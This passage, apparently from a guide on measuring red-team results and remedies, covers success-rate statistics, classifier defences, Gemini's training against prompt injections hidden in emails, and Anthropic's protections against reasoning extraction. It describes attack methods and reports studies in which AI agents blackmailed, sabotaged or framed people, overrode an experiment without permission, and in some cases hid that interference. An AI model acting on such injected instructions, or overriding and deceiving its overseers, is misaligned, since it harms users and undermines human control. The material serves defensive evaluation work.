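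The interval for 42 of 300 doesn't account for the judge's errors, which is why the interval for the corrected rate was wider. It is also valid only if the goals are a random sample of the fraud the company cares about. If the staff who wrote the 300 goals forgot about romance scams, the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

Repeating attempts at the same goals narrows the margin of error less than making the same number of attempts at new goals. In the third row of the table, where a fifth of the goals hold all the weakness, one attempt at each goal gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Ten attempts at each goal, 3,000 in total, reduce it to about 2.5 points. A formula that treats all 3,000 as independent would wrongly give 1.1 points. The 3,000 attempts are only as informative as about 570 independent ones, because repeated attempts at one goal provide no information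 about goals the company didn't choose.

The company can get the right margin by resampling whole goals, a method called the bootstrap. Software draws 300 goals at random from the list, allowing repeats, keeps all ten results for each, and calculates the success rate. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the memory of AI agents, resamples whole cases this way because its questions come in related families.

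The bootstrap fails when every goal gives the same result. If no attempt succeeded, every resample also has a success rate of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Cortex* points out that such an interval doesn't mean the uncertainty is zero.

### When no attack succeeds

A different calculation works for zero successes. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. Zero successes on 300 goals therefore allow a true rate of up to about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials with no successes.

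Attempting each of the 300 goals ten times should leave the company's upper limit at 1%, because the 3,000 attempts are not independent trials. If 1% of all possible fraud goals were completely unprotected, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The company could then attack its 300 goals all year without finding the weakness.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that evaluators who find no harmful outcomes should publish the exact number of trials, what counted as a trial, how many responses they drew per prompt, and the exact 95% upper limit. This is easy to do because evaluators must already have the numbers. Yet in the nine documents it examined, the paper found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

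The paper also covers how often the same attack succeeds on a system with a known weakness. Without this comparison, a success rate of zero may only mean that the attack was poor. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on a weak system and 0.1% of the time on a strong one. Each failure multiplies the odds that the system is weak by 0.98/0.999, so 100 independent failures reduce those odds by a factor of about 7. If the attack instead succeeds 30% of the time on the weak system and still 0.1% on the strong one, just ten failures reduce the odds by a factor of 35. A few failed attempts by a good attacker can therefore be stronger evidence than a hundred by a poor one. The company can check how good its attacker is by first testing the attacker on an older version of its assistant with known weaknesses.

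### Measuring effort

Most of these calculations require attempts to be independent, but a person or automated attacker usually learns from each refusal. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget, however many passes it contains. This rule is sensible, but the result shows only whether the attack succeeded, not how soon.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* recorded the step at which each attack first worked. One method refines its request in steps, and its first step accounted for 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against the newer Fable 5.1. The study concludes that further effort brings diminishing returns. That may be right for the attacks it used, but successes would decline somewhat even if the attacker got no worse, because the easy goals drop out first. Even with 60 equally weak goals in the invented exercise,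 the first attempt reaches about 32, the second 15 and the third 7, because fewer goals remain each time, though those that remain are as weak as before.

*Helpful to a Fault* measures an attacker's effort using a method from medical research on survival times. For each harmful task, it records which of up to ten strategies was the first to succeed. A discovery curve then plots the share of tasks the attacker had completed after one strategy, after two, and so on. The study adds up the curve's heights to get a single number. For example, an attacker might complete 20% of tasks against both assistant A and assistant B by the tenth strategy. If every success against A came on the first strategy, A's total is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If every success against B came on the tenth, B's total is 0.2. The final success rates are identical, but the attacker has to work much harder against B.

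The same approach can isolate the effect of one condition, such as language, by comparing the chance that the next strategy works on tasks where every earlier strategy has failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, using Urdu instead of English multiplied that chance by between 1.18 and 2.08. For Qwen3-Next, using Telugu lowered it, multiplying it by between 0.44 and 0.74. The study doesn't compare its success rates with those of a rival attack, because the two define success differently, and more researchers should take this care.

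A company can also count the messages or minutes until half the sessions succeed. Suppose ten testers in the invented exercise each get 200 messages to obtain a usable scam letter. Six succeed, after 12, 20, 35, 50, 80 and 140 messages, and four run out. The average for the six is 56 messages, but this ignores the four hardest sessions. Counting those four as 200 gives an average of 114, which is still too low because they would have needed more than 200. Half the sessions had succeeded by message 80, and this figure would be the same however much longer the other five sessions took. If only four testers had succeeded, the company could report only that the figure was above 200.

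Sessions may also stop early for other reasons. If one of the unsuccessful testers had gone home after 60 messages, the company would need to count that session among those still running up to message 60 and leave it out afterwards. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *Helpful to a Fault* uses for its curves. It works if testers leave for reasons unrelated to their progress. If they leave because they are stuck, the method makes the assistant look easier to attack than it is.

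The time one tester takes to reach a first success is a very noisy measure. If every message has an independent 1% chance of working, the first success comes after 100 messages on average, but in 95% of sessions it comes between about the 3rd message and the 370th. If one tester needs three hours before a fix and six hours afterward, the difference is almost no evidence that the fix helped.

The effort an attack takes is more informative than its success rate when that rate is close to 0% or 100% for every system. The AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, so a success rate can't distinguish between them. But Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Harmful biological requests took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. An amateur might well give up before five hours,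 though a determined group wouldn't. A success rate is more useful for everyday harms, where many people try once or twice and the company wants to know how often they will succeed.

The number of hours an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. A specialist may need ten minutes for an attack that would take a former fraud investigator a week, so the company should use people of similar skill on every system it compares and report how much their times vary. Measuring effort in money makes human and automated attacks easier to compare, but the cost of an automated attack falls as models become cheaper, even if the target doesn't change.

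### What public trackers report

Gray Swan's tracker reports one-attempt failure rates for its tests of chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of failing in one attempt in the chemical test, and Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance. Over 50 independent attempts per goal, those rates could rise as high as 51% and 95% if each model were equally likely to fail on every goal. They could also stay at 1.4% and 5.7% if each model always failed on the same few goals and never on the others. From the one-attempt rates alone, we can't even tell which model would do worse over 50 attempts.

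Gray Swan's public contests instead count each user message as an attempt, and people succeeded on 2.8% of about 5.7 million attempts. In the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, models' rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A contestant who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation adds one success and ten attempts to the contest's totals, but a test that counted whole conversations would record one success in one attempt. The contest rates therefore aren't comparable with the one-attempt rates from the chemical and biological tests.

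In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports effort in dollars, such as $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 across all domains and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For the two models on which it found none, it correctly gives only a lower bound on the cost, since the search never succeeded. These estimates are based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the cost to an expert should be lower.

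MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* measures the gap between the share of safe responses to ordinary test prompts and the share under attack, using the same evaluators for both. The gap shows how much the attack reduces safety, but it can favour a system that was already unsafe. A system that falls from 95% safe responses to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of 10. The second system is less safe both with and without the attack, so readers need both rates as well as the gap.

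None of these figures includes false refusals. Scale Labs' FORTRESS benchmark, which covers risks to national security and public safety, gives each model one score for risky answers and another for refusing harmless requests.

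## Turning findings into fixes

Suppose people in the invented fraud exercise read all 42 responses the judge flagged and confirm that 29 are harmful. Many of the attacks may exploit the same weakness, so handing the company's engineers 29 separate problems would probably waste their time.

### From a logged finding to a change

The team first has to reproduce each finding. The log should contain the whole conversation and the assistant's version and settings, so that the team can run the same attack perhaps 20 times. If 14 runs succeed, engineers can compare the success rate after a fix with that baseline. If none succeeds, the finding should stay open, since 20 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

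Reproducing an attack can also show that the fault lies somewhere unexpected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a bug bounty on Anthropic's filters in which one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The filter had caught the harmful answer, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) afterwards, so retraining the filter would not have fixed the problem. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading, which means the grader needed improvement. Participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, or obtained very long answers that collected points through their length.

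The team then groups findings that seem to share a cause. In the invented exercise, 17 of the 29 findings might involve parcel messages that the filter never checks, 8 might come from users who claim to train bank staff, and 4 might have nothing in common. If the team extends the filter to parcel messages and this stops only 15 of the 17 attacks, the other two have a different cause.

Each group of findings needs a severity rating based on its worst confirmed result. The number of findings is a poor guide to severity because it depends heavily on where testers looked. The company could adapt Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, although Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have not agreed on a framework.

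What to fix first depends on more than severity. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists four considerations: whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works across questions without making the model's answers worse, what each possible response to it would cost, and how that response would affect legitimate users. A moderately serious attack that anyone can copy from a forum may be more urgent than a more serious one that took an expert three weeks to find.

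Finally, each group gets a deadline and a named owner with the authority to change the faulty part. Two deadlines are often better, one for a stopgap and one for a lasting repair. Anthropic expects to adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days but allows weeks to months for new kinds of defence. The invented company might give its filter engineer three days to include parcel messages, and its head of training six weeks to deal with the false bank trainers. The company should also decide who may accept the risk if a deadline passes.

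### Comparing the remedies

The entries in this table are mostly judgements, and a particular system may differ.

| Remedy | Speed | Breadth | Durability | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Days to months | Every product that uses the model, if the lesson generalises | Uncertain; later training may undo it | Hard to predict; the model may start avoiding a whole subject |
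| New or retrained classifier | Hours to build, sometimes days to release | Only the subjects it covers and the traffic it checks | Needs updates as attacks change | Adjustable, but catching more attacks usually means blocking more legitimate requests |
| Product or tool limits | Hours to weeks | Every attack that needs the tool | Good while the limit remains | Everyone loses the restricted function |
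| Account monitoring | Fast for known patterns, but often after the answer has gone out | Can reveal attacks nobody anticipated | Attackers can open new accounts | Few refusals, but some wrongful suspensions |
| Delaying release | Immediate | The whole new version, but nothing already on sale | Ends on release day | Nobody gets the new version |

A classifier is often the best stopgap. Anthropic reports that it can train a new one in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours. But a classifier protects only the traffic it checks, as Anthropic found when a setting switched off its biological filters for contractors.

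When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million messages to the invented assistant ask for help with fraud. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will stop about 500 legitimate messages. If it wrongly blocks 0.38%, it will stop about 3,800.

Limiting a model's tools suits harms that depend on the model taking an action. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that it could help people produce and distribute spam. The company developed new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse, so other users could keep it. A broader block is simpler but can also stop legitimate work. According to SecurityBrief UK, Claude Fable 5 is intended to block not only ransomware but also penetration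 testing and exploit development, which security professionals do legitimately.

Monitoring is most useful when an attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic's threat model for biological and chemical weapons assumes dozens of requests over weeks or months, which gives staff time to notice a suspicious account. Monitoring can also use slower, more powerful classifiers, because they don't have to keep up with a live conversation. A fraudster may need the model to write only one letter, so monitoring would often come too late for the first victim.

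### Why a model may learn only the examples

Suppose the invented company trains its assistant on the 17 parcel conversations, each with a good refusal. All 17 examples fit the rule "decline to write material meant to deceive a victim", but they also fit "decline anything that mentions a parcel". Training adjusts the model to match the examples, and these examples don't favour the broader rule. If the model learns the parcel rule, it will still write fake bank letters, and it will refuse to help a pensioner who asks whether a parcel message is genuine. It will also get a perfect score if the company replays the 17 attacks.

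The company can make the narrow rule fail during training by adding scams that don't mention parcels and harmless questions that do. It can also vary the language, the length and the reason the user gives. The model may still learn a rule that is too narrow, but fewer such rules will fit the training data.

In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that when they trained models on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers, though they give no figures for how large the failure was.

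An older comparison was more favourable to red-team data. In a 2022 memo on their study with crowdworkers, Ganguli and colleagues reported that models using red-team data, through rejection sampling or training on human feedback, produced less harmful output than plain or prompted models. The workers improvised their attacks, so the benefit extended to conversations the developers had not seen. But the two groups of models also differed in method. A cleaner test would have used the same method with and without the red-team data.

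Anthropic later tested a method closer to a quick repair. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date, had a language model write variations on attacks from the first half, and trained a classifier on those variations. On the second half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the attacks by date is a fairly good test because a company always has to train on past attacks and face future ones. However, the later attackers were trying to beat the old system, so none of them could respond to the new classifier, and they may have used many of the same techniques as the earlier attackers. The repair also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

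### Constitutional Classifiers

With Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic tried to make filters less dependent on known attacks by training them on written rules. Staff listed forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model generated requests and answers for each subject, and software translated, paraphrased and disguised them to produce more training examples. One filter checked the user's message, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway.

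Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten questions, but none of their 113 reports contained one.

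The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Few people would accept an assistant that refused so often, so the test mainly showed that very strict filters are hard to defeat.

Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the filters' thresholds and trained the filters from a smaller model. It tested the revised filters with 10,000 synthetic attacks, all concerning chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

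Part of the drop in refusals came from covering fewer subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the revised method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the filters had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. That is still far below 44%, but nobody repeated the long human test on that version.

In the synthetic test, 5,681 of the attacks used techniques and disguises that the team had left out of training. But the team also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, so these 5,681 attacks may not have been completely separate from the fix. No single disguise worked on all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters would also stop universal jailbreaks.

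In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal use it could have patched them.

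Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. A two-day test would therefore probably have missed the weakness. The challenge also gave participants more help than a real attacker would have, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. But Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so some skilled people may have started late.

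Almost 14,000 people tried the system, but the widely reported count of 339 participants includes only those who got past the first question. Four successes are about 1% of the smaller group and 0.03% of everyone who tried. Neither percentage is a good measure of how safe the filters were, since one published universal jailbreak could be enough for everyone to get past them. The hours of work are more informative, and they suggest that the filters made new attacks much harder to find.

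### The later version of the classifiers

Further testing showed that several weaknesses arose because the original filters checked requests and answers separately. If a user had made "food flavourings" a code for dangerous chemicals, an answer using that code could look harmless when checked without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

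This used 50% more computing power. Anthropic reduced this overhead by having a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then leads to another check instead of a refusal. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Test messages | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
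|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A weakness counted as high-risk if one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The final design has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. If it had been no better than the separate filters, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three later designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 messages. This is better evidence of improvement, although the questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

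These were new human attacks, so the results are stronger evidence for the redesign than a score on stored attacks would be, but they still depend on who attacked. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, has since found failures in three generations of classifier.

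The reduction in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. But the separate filters in the newer study had a false refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final design's rate was about 32% lower than that. The final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it, which is presumably acceptable because it costs so much less to run.

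### Defending Gemini against instructions hidden in data

Google DeepMind tried to fix the model itself. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injections in emails and calendar entries. A user asks Gemini for a summary, and the email or entry contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini issued the correct command with the private data in it.

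To train Gemini 2.5 to resist hidden instructions, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations. They paired each attack with a response that ignored the hidden instruction and completed the user's task. They also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but left out the calendar tool, so the researchers could test whether the model also resisted attacks in a tool it hadn't been trained on.

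The researchers first replayed attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These 1,799 prompts involved five tools that were absent from the training data, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, so the model had learned something that applied beyond the tools in its examples. The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
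|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over different wordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, but the training almost completely failed on the calendar tool, where tree search still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Random tokens almost stopped working on both tools, so the training seems to have generalised across tools against that attack but hardly at all against tree search. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had relied on the replay alone.

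In the hardest case, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than the training. With the warning alone, tree search succeeded against Gemini 2.0 on the calendar tool 10.8% of the time. With both the warning and the training, the rate was 6.2%. But the warning may also stop the model from sharing information that the user wants shared, such as a passport number with a travel agent.

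Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard. That score suggests the model still handles ordinary conversation well, but such leaderboards don't measure how often an agent wrongly ignores a legitimate instruction in an email.

### Training on a narrow test or on general advice

Red-team exercises can also find misconduct by the model itself. In Anthropic's tests, an AI agent in a fictional company could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

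Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The researchers then generated better responses to the same kind of situation, in which the assistant explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

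Training on just 3 million tokens of very different data produced the same improvement. The data were conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the assistant gave a careful answer. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and had no tools. The model trained on this advice also misbehaved least overall in a separate automated audit. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, even when it nearly eliminated the behaviour in the original test.

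The narrow training was therefore worse than no training in one respect, because it removed the warning sign but left much of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. It is risky when the test represents a much broader weakness.

In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, hardly better than before training, so the general subject matter was not enough by itself. The quality of the explanations may therefore matter more than the choice of situations. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and other developers might get different results.

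*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later looked for other failures in newer models. In one fictional scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory disagreed with an experiment it had to run. Each of five Claude models, all released after Anthropic began using the broader methods, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. The Claude models told the team every time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

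The Claude results are mixed evidence about generalisation. The models' openness about the interference may reflect the better training, but they still overrode the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to provoke failures and developed it partly against Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates don't represent normal use. They also didn't report results for Claude Sonnet 4 in this scenario, which would have helped show whether the training made a difference.

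### An agent that repaired a model

AI agents can now carry out much of this work. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol spent 12 hours repairing a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. The agent wrote training conversations, trained a candidate model, measured the result, and then started again from the damaged model using what it had learned.

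Candidates could be tested repeatedly on 338 development questions, while another 337 were held out until a final candidate had been chosen. Another model then judged each response to the held-out questions three times. Judgements of harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for Google's official release. Judgements that the model had refused a harmless request rose from 0 to 25 of 348.

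The repaired model clearly improved on questions the agent had not used. But both sets came from the same two benchmarks, so the held-out questions were new but of the same kinds. Skye and Eam don't report trying to jailbreak the repaired model. Restoring refusals to a model that once had them may also be easier than fixing a weakness its developer never managed to remove.

Refusals of harmless requests rose by 7.2 percentage points, so the repair also failed a rule set in advance that allowed a rise of at most five. This may be partly chance, since the 348 judgements cover only 116 questions, and the 25 refusals could come from as few as nine. Still, the agent had chosen its candidate after dozens of attempts on the development questions, and repeated selection tends to favour a candidate that happens to suit those questions. The combined safety score on the held-out questions was 93.3,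 against 79.5 for the official release, so a team that looked only at this score would have accepted the repair.

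## Testing whether a fix worked and lasted

The agent that restored Gemma's refusals raised the model's score on held-out questions, but a score can rise without a model becoming harder to misuse. Skye and Eam warn that such rewards can favour exploiting the score. They suggest checking repairs on new kinds of scenario and on other models, with human review.

A company has three main ways to check a fix. It can replay the old attacks, run an adaptive retest in which attackers adjust their attacks to the fix, or measure how often harmful use succeeds in live traffic. A replay takes hours and gives the weakest evidence. Measuring live traffic comes closest to what the company wants to know, but it also makes it hardest to tell what caused a change.

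### Replaying the old attacks

Suppose the invented fraud company has extended its filter to parcel messages and retrained the assistant to deal with false bank trainers. It replays the 42 attacks whose responses the judge had flagged, and two still work. The apparent 95% reduction probably overstates the improvement, because the company picked attacks that had each triggered the judge once, partly by luck. If it replayed them on the old version, perhaps only 28 would trigger the judge again, and the fair comparison would be between 28 and 2. The company should therefore run every attack several times on both versions.

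A recorded attack can also fail on replay just because the fixed assistant words an answer differently. The attacker's third message, for example, usually responds to the assistant's second answer, so it no longer fits if that wording changes. A human attacker would adjust the message in seconds. This problem is worst in long conversations, so a replay may overstate the improvement on the attacks that took testers the most work.

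The largest problem with replaying earlier attacks is that the engineers have already seen them. Gemini 2.5 did much better when Shi and colleagues replayed earlier attacks than it did against newly developed ones.

A replay is much better at showing that a fix failed than that it worked. Two working attacks are enough to prove that the hypothetical fix is incomplete. The company should therefore keep the recorded attacks and run them on every new version.

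A team can get somewhat stronger evidence without new attackers by using tests that differ from those used to develop the fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve results on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in automated multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. A method that only taught a model the answers to one benchmark would be unlikely to do well on all of these tests. But none of them includes an attacker who studies the fixed model and looks for a way around the fix.

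### Giving attackers the same budget again

*Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that real attackers typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. An adaptive retest imitates this, and it is fair only if the attack budget is the same before and after the fix. That budget must include the number of goals and attempts, the length of conversations, the testers' access and pay, and whether they can see the result of one attempt before making the next.

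The testers are harder to keep constant. If the invented company brings back its original testers, they may do better just because they have had weeks of practice, while new testers may do worse because they have had none. A software attacker built on this month's best model will probably beat one built on last spring's.

The company can avoid all three problems by attacking both versions at the same time. It randomly assigns each tester or software session to the old or new version without revealing which, as in the crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues. Keeping the old version available takes some resources, but the company no longer has to compare two rounds held months apart.

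The company also has to decide how much to tell the testers about the fix. Testers who don't know that the filter now checks parcel messages may waste half their attempts on an approach that a real fraudster would have abandoned after a week. Telling them makes the test harder to pass and the result more likely to hold up against real fraudsters.

Even a fair retest can miss an approach that none of the testers thinks of, or one that takes longer than the budget allows.

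### Measuring harmful use in live traffic

Only live traffic shows what real attackers ask for and how long they persist. To learn this, a company needs a monitor that can find harmful conversations among a huge number of ordinary ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment. This takes little computing power because Claude has already processed the conversation.

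On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss counts as harmless. The two may make the same mistakes, because an attacker who gets Claude to treat a request as innocent may also get it to classify the conversation as safe.

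If 100 of every million conversations are harmful, the monitor flags about 78 of them along with roughly 10,000 harmless ones. People or a better classifier must then review the flagged conversations before anyone can calculate a rate.

Changing the monitor can change how much misuse is recorded even if the actual amount stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment, in which the model that held a conversation also assesses it, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. If a company adopted self-assessment in the same month as a fix, recorded misuse might rise even though the fix had worked. Under self-assessment, changing the model also changes the monitor. A fair comparison would run one fixed monitor over stored conversations from before and after the fix.

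The success rate can also be misleading without the number of attempts. If attackers succeed in 18.6% of 1,000 attempts, they get 186 harmful results, but if the rate falls to 8.1% and attempts triple, they get 243. Conversely, a good filter may drive away amateurs and leave a few specialists who have a higher success rate, so the overall rate would rise while total harm falls. The company should report both the success rate and the number of attempts.

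Published accounts of real misuse usually contain neither. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over about eight months, including scams and fraud. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases. The only one involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was a case of copying a model's abilities. Better safeguards could explain this, but attackers may equally have preferred cheaper or more familiar models, or avoided detection.

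### The classifiers that protect hidden reasoning

Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning is the fullest published case in which a developer used all three tests on one set of safeguards. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic doesn't show users the full text. Other developers try to extract it to train their own models, a practice called distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, gives Anthropic's estimate of how much the full text helps in training. A model trained on complete reasoning from Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

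Anthropic built classifiers to stop the extraction of reasoning and tested successive versions partly with Anvil, its automated attacker. It scored each leak by how complete the extracted reasoning was and counted only leaks that scored above a set threshold. 智东西 reports this from Anthropic's technical post.

| Test | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: share of recorded attacks that the classifier missed | Not given | 31.5% | 0.4% |
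| Adaptive: requests before half the sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: requests before half the sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: share of extraction attempts that succeeded | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic: share of extraction attempts that succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Results improved on all three tests, which is much better evidence than improvement on any one of them would be. But they suggest very different amounts of progress. In the replay, the share of missed attacks fell by a factor of nearly 80, which suggests that the weakness has almost disappeared. In the adaptive test, the attacker needed about three times as many requests as before but still succeeded in half its sessions.

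Needing three times as many requests might discourage a casual attacker. At one request per second, roughly the speed of Anthropic's human experts, the time needed to find a working approach against Opus 5.5 would rise from about 44 minutes to two and a half hours. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to a single campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax. An attacker on that scale could easily send 9,003 requests, so the protection depends on how soon Anthropic notices and blocks the working approach.

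The adaptive test used a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the classifier versions in the same order. Fixed starting points make the versions easier to compare, but they also make the test more like a replay, because the attacker begins with strategies the developer already knows. The later classifier may therefore look better against these strategies than it would against new ones.

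The most striking result is the 0% for Fable 5.1 in live traffic, but 智东西 doesn't say how many attempts there were, so the result can't be used to set a useful upper limit on the true rate. The live figure also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. Comparing the adaptive test with the live data is complicated too, because Fable 5.1 is the only model named in both.

### Separating the fix from everything else

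Anthropic says that the fall in live traffic can't all be due to its work with Anvil, because it improved other protections in the same period. For example, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which blocks one way of repeatedly trying to extract the models' reasoning. Older models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits, and since 24 September they also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

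Any of these could lower the success rate even if the classifiers had stayed the same. Bans and charges remove the most persistent attackers, who probably succeed most often. The limits on editing may also help explain why the live rate fell to zero on Fable 5.1 but only to 8.1% on Opus 5. The classifiers covered both models, but only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are named as having the new limits. This is only a guess, because the two models may also have faced different attackers.

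Attackers can change targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The success rate of attacks on the older model could have changed within a day because different people were attacking it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods together reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A combined result may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether harm has fallen, but a company deciding which methods to keep needs to know what each one contributed, especially if some of them inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic's methods required some developers to update their software, and users now pay for some requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

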